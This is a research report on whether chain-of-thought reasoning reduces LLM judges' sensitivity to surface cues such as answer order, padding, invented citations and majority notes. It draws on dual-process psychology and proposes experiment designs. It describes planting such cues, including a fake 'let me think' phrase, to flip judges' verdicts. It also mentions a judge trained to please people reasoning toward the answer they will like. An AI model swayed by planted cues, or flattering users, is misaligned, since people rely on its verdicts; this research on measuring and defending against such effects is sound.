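# Does chain-of-thought reasoning displace surface cues in language model judgments?

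## Model judges, surface cues and chains of thought

Large language models, which are programs that continue text, are now commonly used to grade text written by other models. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge and the grading model a judge. Developers use the verdicts to rank chatbots on benchmarks and as rewards in training, where a judge's quirks can pass into the model being trained.

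The verdicts of language model judges shift with features that have little to do with quality, such as the order of the answers, their length, or whether they cite an expert. This weakness is well documented. Many recent models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and this report examines whether that reasoning fixes the problem.

### How a model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Multiple choice is similar to pairwise comparison in that the model picks from a list of options, and their order can affect its choice. Most experiments on cues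 use pairs because flipped verdicts are easy to count.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the judge typical written instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge writes a short explanation and then its verdict. They still measured effects of order, length and names, even though the instructions explicitly told the judge to ignore them.

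Suppose a user asks which weighs more, a litre of water or a litre of olive oil. Answer A is "Water. Oil is less dense, which is why it floats." Answer B is "Olive oil, because it is thicker." A is correct. An experimenter then adds a made-up reference to B, "(Hallam, M. (2014). Physical Properties of Kitchen Liquids, p. 88)", and changes nothing else. If the judge chose A before and chooses B now, the reference is the most likely cause. A test item like this, where the cue favours the worse answer, is called a conflict item.

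### The cues, and when they are fair evidence

A surface cue is a feature of the input that can change a verdict but has no bearing on the quality being judged. Five such cues come up often.

| Cue | How to plant it in the oil example | When it is fair evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Show B first instead of A | Never |
| Length | Have B repeat its claim in four more sentences | When the extra text adds correct, relevant detail |
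| Authority | Give B a citation or an expert's name | When the expert is real, knows the field and did make the claim |
| Majority opinion (bandwagon) | Add a note that 90% of people prefer B | When the people exist, judged for themselves and know something about the matter |
| Source label | Put a famous model's name on B and an old model's name on A | When the source's record tells the judge more than it can check in the answer |

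Position is the easiest cue to isolate, since swapping two answers changes neither of them. With every other cue, the experimenter has to make sure that it adds nothing of substance to the answer. To pad an answer, Ye and colleagues had a model add sentences that were on topic but gave no new information. New information would have been a legitimate reason to prefer the longer answer, because their judge was supposed to reward detail.

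Authority is the hardest surface cue to separate from real evidence of quality. A judge that cannot verify a claim in chemistry is right to rely on a real chemist, but an invented citation can mislead in either direction. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran most of the tests of Ye and colleagues with newly generated citations, one of which attributes to Nelson Mandela a quotation about the last step in a bird leaving the nest. A judge that marks an answer down for such a reference may be right to do so. Lukassen and colleagues leave the question open and say that only a test with real citations could settle it.

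Bias also differs from plain error. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, count a verdict as biased when it changes systematically with the cue or the surrounding context while the quality of the answers stays fixed. A judge that prefers B because it wrongly treats oil as denser than water has made an error of knowledge that involves no cue. The distinction matters here because reasoning could well correct errors of knowledge without changing a cue's influence.

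### How the cues came to light

Zheng and colleagues ran their position test on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions they had written for chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. This was partly due to the assistants' names, and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the experimenters relabelled them. The test is harsh because even people could not always tell the two answers apart.

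The repetitive-list test checks whether judges favor longer answers. It used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased copy was placed before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made each point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. The sample is small, but it is enough to show a gap this large. The judges were still useful. On MT-bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

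Ye and colleagues turned such tests into a system called CALM. It covers twelve biases: the five cues in the table (CALM calls length "verbosity" and the source label "compassion fade"), emotional tone, irrelevant notes about an assistant, notes about its identity, neglect of faulty logic, a judge's preference for its own answers, being told that an answer is a refined version, and the effect of chain-of-thought prompting itself. For most of these, CALM inserts the cue automatically and checks whether the verdict changes. Ye and colleagues tested six judges, and none was the most robust on every test. Claude-3.5 was the most robust of the six when the answers swapped places, keeping 83.2% of its verdicts, but the least robust when a note claimed that most people preferred one answer, keeping 61.0%.

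The judges of 2026 appear less sensitive to the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues gave the same prompts to two of the older judges and five current ones. Swapping the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any of the current models. Three of the five current judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, ran with their reasoning switched off and wrote only the short explanation that the prompt asks for. A long chain of thought at the time of judging therefore can't explain the weaker position effect in those three.

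### Three measures, and what each one misses

Accuracy is the share of verdicts in which the judge picks the better answer. Computing it requires knowing which answer is better, either from a checkable solution or from human ratings.

Ye and colleagues define the robustness rate as the share of items on which the verdict stays the same after a cue is planted. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

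Consistency under order swap is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. CALM's "consistency rate" is instead the share of verdicts that stay the same when the identical prompt is run twice. Interpreting the robustness rate requires this second number, because models often give different outputs for the same prompt. In the rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B kept 85% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped and 91% when nothing changed, so the swap accounts for about 6 changed verdicts in 100 rather than 15. They call this difference the excess and show that it can understate a cue's effect but not overstate it, as long as chance flips verdicts equally often with and without the cue.

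A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong most of the time. If the longer answer is better in four of ten pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer is 40% accurate. Its choices stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped or when it is told that a majority prefers one of them, so its consistency and its robustness to the majority cue are both 100%. Suppose a second judge gets eight of the pairs right based on their content and, in the two closest pairs, picks whichever answer comes first. Its consistency is only 80%, but its accuracy over both orders is 90%. Choosing between the two by consistency would therefore favor the less accurate judge.

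Real models do something similar. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, in both orders, and checked the rankings against human ones. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, kept its choice when the order was swapped in only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's flips were mostly on pairs close in quality, where a flip does little harm to the ranking. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) likewise found, across more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges, that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers.

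A judge's accuracy can rise because it is responding to a surface cue. When Lukassen and colleagues attached an invented citation to the worse answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose that answer less often, and its accuracy rose by 19 percentage points. When they attached the same kind of citation to the better answer, its accuracy fell by 36 points. A test with citations only on worse answers would have recorded an improvement, even though the citation influenced the verdicts in both cases. Zhou and colleagues similarly criticize the robustness rate because it ignores whether the original verdict was right. Their own measure counts only verdicts that change from correct to wrong when the cue is added.

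### Kinds of chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. The oldest way to get one is to ask for it in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve each mathematics problem on its own before grading two other models' solutions. On ten problems, each shown in both orders, the number of times it accepted a wrong solution fell from 14 out of 20 to 6. Ye and colleagues used a similar instruction and found accuracy gains ranging from 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo to 7% for GLM-4. These results show that reasoning can make a judge more accurate, but neither test planted a surface cue, so they do not show that reasoning makes a judge less responsive to one.

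The standard judge prompt already asks for a short explanation before the verdict, which is a small chain of thought. A "no reasoning" condition in an experiment may therefore mean a judge that outputs one letter or one that writes a paragraph first, and these are quite different baselines.

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought without being asked, because their developers trained them to. *TACLer* (2026) describes the usual form, found in DeepSeek-R1 for instance, as a long thinking passage between special markers, followed by the final solution. In this passage the model can backtrack and check its own steps. A reasoning model has usually also been trained differently from an ordinary one, so a difference between their results in an experiment could come from the reasoning or the training.

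Hybrid models allow a cleaner test because one model can judge the same items with and without reasoning, using identical weights (the numbers set by training). *HRBench* (2026) defines a thinking mode as a setting that controls how many tokens (word fragments) a model may use for reasoning before it answers. The simplest version is an on/off switch. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, lists Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B as hybrid models. OLMo 3.1 instead has two separate sets of weights, one for thinking and one for direct answers.

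The switch that turns reasoning off in hybrid models is imperfect. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared hybrid models in "off" mode with a model trained only for direct answers, and found that the hybrids wrote longer replies with some reflective phrases. Such leakage would shrink any measured difference between the two modes. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash have no "off" mode, so Lukassen and colleagues could only set their hidden reasoning to low effort.

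### What reasoning might do to a cue

If a judge without reasoning is misled by the invented book in the oil and water example, turning its reasoning on has several possible outcomes.

The judge might work out that oil floats and choose A with or without the citation. This is displacement, meaning that the cue no longer affects the verdict when the judge reasons. A popular reading of dual-process theories, in which slow deliberation corrects quick intuition, would suggest this outcome.

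Alternatively, the density argument and the citation might coexist, with the argument pulling the judge towards A while the citation still pulls it towards B. On a question this easy, the argument outweighs the citation and the verdict is right. Counting flipped verdicts could therefore make coexistence look like displacement, even though the citation would still tip a closer case.

The third possibility is steering, in which the cue shapes the argument and the argument produces the verdict. The judge might start by noting that B rests on a published reference and A on none, and then argue for B. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and Aji in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the answers' surface form. That pattern would fit steering, but it would also fit a judge that settled on its verdict first and found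 the reasons afterwards. In the mathematics test of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's own working often repeated the mistake in the solutions it was about to grade. The misleading material there was wrong content rather than a surface cue, but it did get into the reasoning.

Finally, new cues might replace old ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, while all five judges from 2026 penalized them. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts by these five judges, beyond the changes expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues tested a cue that imitates reasoning by placing the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between two answers, so that the second, worse one looked like a considered correction of the first. With the phrase added, 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts became wrong, including some that flipped by chance.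 The figure was 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, so susceptibility to the appearance of reflection is not limited to reasoning models.

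## What dual-process theories predict

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into a fast, automatic kind, called System 1 or Type 1, and a slow, effortful kind, called System 2 or Type 2. Most of these theories predict that slow thinking displaces surface cues in some situations but not in others, and the situations differ between theories. The popular version, in which slow thinking corrects fast thinking, predicts displacement without such conditions.

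### The heuristic-systematic model

The heuristic-systematic model comes from research on persuasion and covers several of the cues that affect language model judges. Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, describe its two modes. Systematic processing means paying close attention to all the available information and thinking it through. Heuristic processing means noticing an easy cue and applying a learned rule to it, such as "experts know best", "argument length equals argument strength" or "consensus implies correctness". These rules match the authority, length and majority cues in tests of judges. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give no rule about the order of answers, so the model predicts little about position bias.

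People pick up these rules because they often work. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that if the strong messages a person has encountered were usually longer, that person comes to treat length as a sign of strength. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to rely on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

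The model also predicts when people think carefully. They prefer to use the least effort, but they also want a certain level of confidence in their judgment, which rises with the stakes. They rely on the cue alone if it makes them confident enough. Otherwise, they think systematically, provided that they have the time and the knowledge. The cue can still affect their judgment when they do, because both modes can operate together, and the model includes three hypotheses about what happens in that case.

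Under the attenuation hypothesis, a cue loses its effect when careful thinking turns up information that contradicts it. In the oil and water example, a reader who works out that oil floats is no longer swayed by the invented book cited for the wrong answer.

Under the additivity hypothesis, when the content and the cue support the same answer, each adds to the judgment. If the experimenter had attached the book to the correct answer, the reader would accept that answer because of the density argument, and a little more readily because of the book.

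The bias hypothesis applies when the content is inconclusive. The cue leads the reader to expect good or bad arguments, and the reader interprets them accordingly. For example, someone who doesn't know which liquid is denser might take "because it is thicker" for a sensible explanation when a reference follows it, and for a guess when none does.

Attenuation corresponds to displacement, additivity to coexistence, and bias to steering. The model predicts attenuation when a cue conflicts with clear content. An experimenter who plants cues only on clearly worse answers could therefore find complete displacement and still miss an effect of the same cue when it agrees with the content or when the content is ambiguous.

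### Chaiken's experiments of 1980

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read an interview in which a university administrator argued, for example, for a switch to trimesters. The administrator made himself likeable or unlikeable by first praising or insulting undergraduates, and then gave either six arguments or two. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to get it right. They changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likeability made no significant difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic changed their opinions more when the administrator was likeable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference.

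These results are weaker evidence of displacement than they appear. Showing that involvement changes a cue's effect requires comparing the size of the effect between the two groups, and neither comparison was significant (p = 0.24 for the number of arguments and 0.25 for likeability). On a 15-point scale, the likeable administrator moved opinions 0.6 points further than the unlikeable one among the involved students, and 1.4 points further among the others. The cue may well have lost influence, but we can't conclude from these data that it lost all of it.

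In a second experiment, with 80 students, the interaction was significant. Among students with little at stake, one argument from a likeable speaker shifted opinions by 4.68 points, while five arguments from an unlikeable speaker shifted them by 2.18. Among students with more at stake, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive, though the difference wasn't significant. But the likeable speaker always gave one argument and the unlikeable speaker always gave five, so the design can't show whether extra thought reduced the effect of likeability or increased the effect of the arguments.

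### The answering machine experiment

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, tested all three hypotheses in one design. Their participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. It came from either Consumer Reports, a credible source, or a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart. The description's arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of the two.

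The researchers also varied how much the task mattered. They told some participants that they belonged to a small group whose opinions would count heavily, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told others that they belonged to a large group, that individual opinions were unimportant, and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere. Everyone then reported their attitude towards the machine and listed their thoughts about the description.

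When the task was unimportant, the source alone determined attitudes. People liked the machine better if Consumer Reports had described it, whether the arguments were strong, weak or mixed. The source affected attitudes directly, not by changing the thoughts people listed.

When the task was important and the arguments were clear, the source's effect depended on whether it agreed with the arguments. When they conflicted, with Consumer Reports giving weak arguments or Kmart giving strong ones, only the arguments affected attitudes, as the attenuation hypothesis predicts. When they agreed, both affected attitudes, as the additivity hypothesis predicts. In that case, the arguments worked through people's thoughts about the product, and the source had a direct effect.

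When the description was ambiguous, participants with an important task thought more favourably about the machine if its mixed arguments came from Consumer Reports than if they came from Kmart, and these thoughts influenced their attitudes. The source therefore biased their careful thinking. It also affected their attitudes directly, so steering and coexistence occurred in the same condition.

The mediation finding has two limits. In the procedure Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, participants reported their attitudes before listing their thoughts, so some of the thoughts may have been justifications after the fact. The researchers could also randomly assign sources and arguments but not thoughts, so the evidence linking thoughts to attitudes is correlational.

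A later study by Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood also report, used a majority cue. Students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed compulsory comprehensive exams, but received no arguments. Those the policy would affect had thoughts that leaned towards the majority view, and these thoughts shaped their attitudes. A poll of 1,000 students also persuaded them more than a poll of ten, whereas students with nothing at stake followed the majority regardless of the poll's size. If a reasoning judge behaves like the students with a stake, a note about majority opinion should affect its verdict through its reasoning, and a large survey should affect it more than a handful of votes.

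A mismatch between cue and content can prompt careful thinking. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) found that people given an unimportant task still processed a message systematically when its cue and content disagreed, but relied mainly on heuristics when the two agreed. Even a judge with little reason to deliberate might therefore do better on items where cue and content conflict than on items where they agree.

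Extensive thought is not necessarily open-minded. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which some participants aimed to get along with a discussion partner and others aimed to reach a valid opinion. Both groups listed equally many relevant thoughts about a balanced essay, but the first group ended up much closer to the partner's supposed view. A language model judge rewarded in training for pleasing people could likewise reason at length towards the answer it predicts they will like.

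### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is another dual-process account of persuasion, which Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) summarise in detail in *Persuasion by a Single Route*. The model places people on a scale from no thought about a message to complete thought about everything relevant in it. People near the bottom of the scale rely on cues (the peripheral route). As they think more, cues influence them less and arguments influence them more, so people near the top rely on arguments (the central route).

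The elaboration likelihood model mainly differs from Chaiken and Ledgerwood's model in that it expects a trade-off between cues and arguments, while theirs expects a cue to keep its own effect whenever the content agrees with it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood present the elaboration likelihood model's two routes as mutually exclusive. This seems to overstate the difference, since Kruglanski and Thompson quote that model as allowing some joint influence at most points on the scale.

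Petty offered four explanations for why cues lose influence. People focused on the arguments may no longer have the cue in mind when they reach a judgment. The arguments may outweigh the cue. Thinking less about the cue may lead people to evaluate it less strongly. People may also remember the cue but discount it as irrelevant.

A judge that discounts an invented reference has displaced the cue. If the judge instead gives the reference the same weight as before but gives more weight to the content of the arguments, it has only diluted the cue. The reference then flips fewer verdicts, but it can still decide close cases.

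In the model, the same feature can also affect judgment in different ways, depending on how much people think. A speaker's attractiveness may be only a cue for people who think little, but an argument for people who think a lot if she is advertising a beauty product. When people think a moderate amount, the speaker can affect how closely they read. Puckett and colleagues found that people examined arguments more carefully when they came from a socially attractive source, which made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. An invented reference might similarly prompt a judge to check the accompanying claim. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did choose answers with invented citations less often, although its reasoning was turned off.

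The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a cue's influence on judgments of clear items shrinks as the judge reasons longer. Its prediction for ambiguous items is less definite, because extensive thought can itself be biased. For instance, a good mood can change the attitudes of people who think hard by making their thoughts about the message more positive.

### Override, parallel processes and rival intuitions

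Other dual-process theories come from research on reasoning problems. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, give a typical problem: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. People regularly accept this argument because they believe its conclusion. The flaw becomes obvious when "humans" replaces "roses". In this example, believability corresponds to the cue and logical validity to the content.

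Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich are the best-known proponents of default-interventionist accounts, in which a quick answer comes first and slower thinking may then intervene. *People Like Logical Truth* summarises a version in which the reasoner has to suppress the quick answer and work out a logical one. More thinking time, greater cognitive capacity and an instruction to think logically are all associated with more correct answers on problems where belief and logic conflict.

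These accounts come closest to the popular version. They imply that longer reasoning displaces the cue on clear items if the model has the knowledge needed to reach the right answer. On ambiguous items, the model may not reach a better answer than its quick one, and the cue then keeps its effect.

Evans's earlier heuristic-analytic theory is less encouraging. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it, a heuristic process first selects what to attend to, and an analytic process then reasons over that selection. A judge that worked this way could reason flawlessly about the reference book's credentials and never consider density. This would be steering, and it could happen even when an item's content is clear.

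*Dual Process Theory of Thought and Default Mode Network* notes that Evans also distinguished parallel models, in which both processes run at once. The usual example is Steven Sloman's 1996 proposal, which has an associative system that works by similarity and a rule-based system that works on symbols. Research on belief bias fits these models reasonably well. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* reports that whether people accepted a conclusion depended on both its believability and the argument's validity.

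Parallel dual-process accounts predict that content and surface cues both influence a language model judge's verdict throughout its reasoning. On these accounts, longer reasoning strengthens the influence of content without removing that of the cue, so content usually determines the verdict on clear items, while the cue does so more often on ambiguous ones. Accuracy alone can't separate the two influences, so psychologists have developed methods such as process dissociation to do this.

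In hybrid accounts, which owe much to Wim De Neys, both quick and slow answers can be heuristic or logical. *The Dual Process model* describes a version in which System 1 produces several intuitions at once, some heuristic and some logical. If one is much stronger, it determines the answer without further thought. If they are about equally strong, deliberation becomes more likely to override the leading one. When the override fails, the person gives the heuristic answer, and any further thinking goes into justifying it.

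The evidence for quick logical intuitions is good but disputed. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, most people who give the analytic answer after a chance to reconsider had already given it in their quick first response. Experiments on base rates in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* also suggest that people can grasp logical structure without slow deliberation. But Kosourikhina and Handley argue that heuristics rather than logic explain the conflict people detect when they deal with invalid inferences. This dispute matters less for language model judges than for psychology, because on either account people can quickly sense that something is wrong without explicit reasoning.

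If the hybrid account fits judges, longer reasoning should change few verdicts on clear items, because the content already dominates the judge's first inclination. The weak position effects that Lukassen and colleagues found in recent judges with reasoning turned off would fit this prediction. When cue and content are evenly matched, reasoning might override the cue, or it might produce a fluent defence of a verdict that the cue had already settled. Deleting the reasoning would change the verdict only if the reasoning had overridden the cue.

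Dual-process theories are about people, so applying them to longer chains of thought in language models requires some extrapolation. The table gives the extrapolated predictions.

| Theory | Condition | Predicted outcome when a judge reasons longer |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic-systematic | Clear content contradicts the cue | Displacement |
| Heuristic-systematic | Clear content agrees with the cue | Coexistence |
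| Heuristic-systematic | Ambiguous content | Steering, plus a direct effect of the cue |
| Elaboration likelihood | Clear content | Displacement or dilution |
| Elaboration likelihood | Ambiguous content | Less reliance on the cue as a shortcut, but possible steering |
| Default-interventionist | Clear content | Displacement, if the judge has the knowledge it needs |
| Default-interventionist | Ambiguous content | The cue keeps its effect |
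| Heuristic-analytic | The cue determines what the judge attends to | Steering, even with clear content |
| Parallel | Clear content | Coexistence, with content usually winning |
| Parallel | Ambiguous content | Coexistence, with the cue deciding more verdicts |
| Hybrid | Content much stronger than the cue | Little change, since the first inclination is already right |
| Hybrid | Cue and content about equally strong | Override in some cases, rationalisation in others |

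Nearly every theory here is compatible with displacement on clear conflict items, so finding it would do little to distinguish between them. Ambiguous items and items on which the cue favours the better answer are more informative.

### Are cues and arguments different kinds of evidence?

Kruglanski and Thompson reject the division between cues and arguments that most of these predictions rest on. Their "unimodel" treats both as functionally equivalent evidence from which people draw conclusions in the same way. Someone who accepts a claim because an expert made it combines a fact about the speaker with a rule that experts tend to be right, just as someone who accepts that olive oil weighs less because it floats combines a fact about oil with a rule about density.

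Chaiken's own research gives this objection some support. In her 1980 experiments, the number of arguments represented the content of the message, which careful readers were supposed to notice. But Chaiken and Ledgerwood list it among the cues that careless readers rely on. The same feature can evidently be either content or a cue, depending on how a person uses it.

Defenders of two processes can accept this and still hold that using a feature as a cue differs from using it as an argument. The elaboration likelihood model allows the same feature to be a cue for one person and an argument for another. Chaiken and her co-authors argued in 1989 that the modes differ in kind, because heuristic processing uses minimal information and relies on stored rules for the rest. The answering machine experiment supports them to some extent, since the source could affect attitudes directly, while the arguments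 affected them through people's thoughts. This evidence isn't decisive, because an inference as short as "Consumer Reports is reliable, so this is probably true" might leave nothing that a participant would think to write down.

The two views make different predictions when a cue is hard to use. Suppose an expert's qualifications are buried in a long, confusing biography. If cues and arguments are the same kind of evidence, more reasoning should increase the influence of those qualifications, just as it does for a difficult argument. A theory in which careful thought favours content over cues would not predict this increase.

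For language model judges, the objection matters most for authority and majority opinion, which are sometimes fair evidence. It has little bearing on position, because the order in which answers appear is never evidence of their quality.

### Do the theories apply to language models?

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski made an early case for the analogy in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023). They gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, new versions of problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

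GPT-3-davinci-003, the most capable of the models before ChatGPT, gave the tempting answer to 80% of 150 such problems and the correct answer to 5%. The 455 human participants gave the tempting answer 55% of the time and the correct answer 38% of the time. ChatGPT-4 got 96% right and never gave the tempting answer. Most ChatGPT responses included written reasoning, which Hagendorff and colleagues compare to a person working with a notepad.

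They then changed the amount of reasoning directly. When they told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because many responses were now wrong in other ways. Counting only the tempting errors would have exaggerated the benefit of reasoning.

Forbidding reasoning had surprisingly little effect on the newer models' accuracy. ChatGPT-3.5 showed no significant change, and ChatGPT-4 fell from 95% to 88% correct, while its tempting but wrong answers rose from 0% to 10%. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that these models had developed better intuitions. Examples could also improve the older model's intuitions, raising its accuracy on bat-and-ball problems from 0% to 78% after it had seen 30 solved ones. These results fit hybrid accounts better than the idea that only slow reasoning can produce the right answer.

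However, these problems are not quite tests of surface cues. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, a preprint of the same research, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed "more than" from the bat-and-ball problems, and GPT-3 then solved all of them. The phrase clearly triggered the error, but it was also part of the problem, and removing it made the arithmetic simpler. A surface cue such as an invented reference can be added or removed without changing the question.

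Models do not always make the same errors as people. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested older models and found that most of their incorrect answers did not come from the cognitive bias that the task targets in people. GPT-3.5 showed human-like biases most often, but in only 21.7% of cases. The much higher rate of tempting answers in GPT-3-davinci-003 suggests that the resemblance to human errors depends heavily on the model and the task.

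The analogy is also open to an objection in principle, because a language model produces every token with the same network, whether the token belongs to a chain of thought or to the verdict. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that each new word comes from an automatic process resembling System 1, and that the model achieves something like System 2 by rereading the problem together with what it has written so far.

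Because the same network produces both the first impression and the reasoning, the reasoning could either displace a cue or be steered by it. The invented reference stays in the text that the model processes at each step, and no separate system, shielded from the reference, checks the first impression. The cue could therefore plausibly steer every step. But written steps also let the model use intermediate results that it might not reach in a single pass. Once the model has written that oil floats, for example, that fact is in the text too and can weigh against the reference.

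Two recent papers draw different conclusions from the same architecture. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a chain of thought may be a sophisticated form of System 1 pattern matching that imitates the format of System 2. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) keeps the distinction between fast and slow thinking but drops the second system. It describes deliberation as the production of a long chain of thought, a learned habit for settling on one answer when several compete. If deliberation is a habit, how well it resists surface cues should depend on how the model learned it.

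*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) is more favourable to the analogy. It explores how thinking that resembles System 2 can emerge when training reinforces the thoughts that lead to reward. By the same logic, training would teach a judge to disregard a false citation only if doing so led to better rewards. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) defends using "System 2 Thinking" more loosely, as a convenient umbrella term for extra computation before an answer, but acknowledges that psychologists mean something richer by it.

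None of these arguments shows what happens to a cue when a model reasons. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested this on shopping decisions in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They use the theory only to predict behaviour, without claiming that models have two systems. They also note that people shift between fast and slow thinking as a situation demands, whereas a model's training and settings largely determine how much it reasons. A model with a fixed setting therefore has no obvious counterpart to the confidence gap that prompts people to think harder.

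Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acted as shopping agents in a simulated online grocery store, choosing between two products in each of six categories. Each model ran with reasoning either off or set to high. In one condition the shop preselected a product, and in another it labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers classified preselection as an automatic influence, which reasoning should weaken, and the label as a reflective one, which works only if the shopper takes in the information. Each product was the one preselected or labelled for half of the agents, so if these nudges had no effect, agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time.

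Both predictions held on average. With reasoning, the models kept the preselected product in 86% of cases instead of 92%, but chose the product with the satisfaction label in 98% instead of 96%. The second change is small in percentage points because the rate was already close to 100%. Reasoning roughly halved the odds of choosing the preselected product and multiplied the odds of choosing the labelled one by 1.7.

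The averages hide large differences between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which amounts to displacement. It strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label mainly in smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which chose the labelled product 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. The larger GPT-5.4 did not show this increase, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time with or without reasoning.

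The result for the label fits the bias and additivity hypotheses, since the shop offered little information that could contradict the label. But customer satisfaction is also a sensible reason to choose one carton of milk over another, so a model that gives it more weight after reasoning may be using the available evidence properly. The experiment included no condition in which the label favoured a clearly worse product.

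## Experiments that can tell displacement from coexistence

Suppose that an invented citation lowers a judge's accuracy by 23 percentage points when the judge answers directly, but by only 7 points when it reasons first. The citation could still be influencing the verdict as strongly as before, even though the smaller drop suggests that reasoning removed most of its influence.

### Why a smaller drop in accuracy is not displacement

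Differences in percentages shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so it helps to convert accuracy to log-odds. The log-odds of a correct verdict are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the judge is right and the probability that it is wrong. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50% accuracy, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88%, 3 to 95% and 4 to 98%.

On a conflict item, where the cue favours the worse answer, a simple model of the judge is:

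log-odds of a correct verdict = content weight − cue weight

The content weight is the log-odds of a correct verdict without the cue. The cue weight is how much those log-odds change when an experimenter adds the cue without changing the content.

Suppose a judge answers a set of questions like the one about oil and water, and its content and cue weights are both 1. It is right 73% of the time without the invented book and 50% with it. If reasoning helps the judge work out the densities more reliably, its content weight might rise to 3 while its cue weight stays at 1. Its accuracy would then be 95% without the book and 88% with it. The book now lowers accuracy by 7 points instead of 23, but it still subtracts 1 from the log-odds, so this is dilution, a form of coexistence. Under displacement, accuracy would be 95% with or without the book.

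Distinguishing 88% from 95% takes a lot of data because a judge that is nearly always right makes few errors to count. With 200 independent verdicts in each condition, a 95% confidence interval around a true cue weight of 1 would run from about 0.6 to 1.4 without reasoning and from about 0.2 to 1.8 with reasoning. Harder items would narrow the second interval because the judge would make more errors on them.

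Experimenters should also put the cue on the better answer, so that the content and cue weights add together. A judge with a content weight of 3 and a cue weight of 1 would then choose the better answer 98% of the time. Some cues have a negative weight, as invented citations did for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

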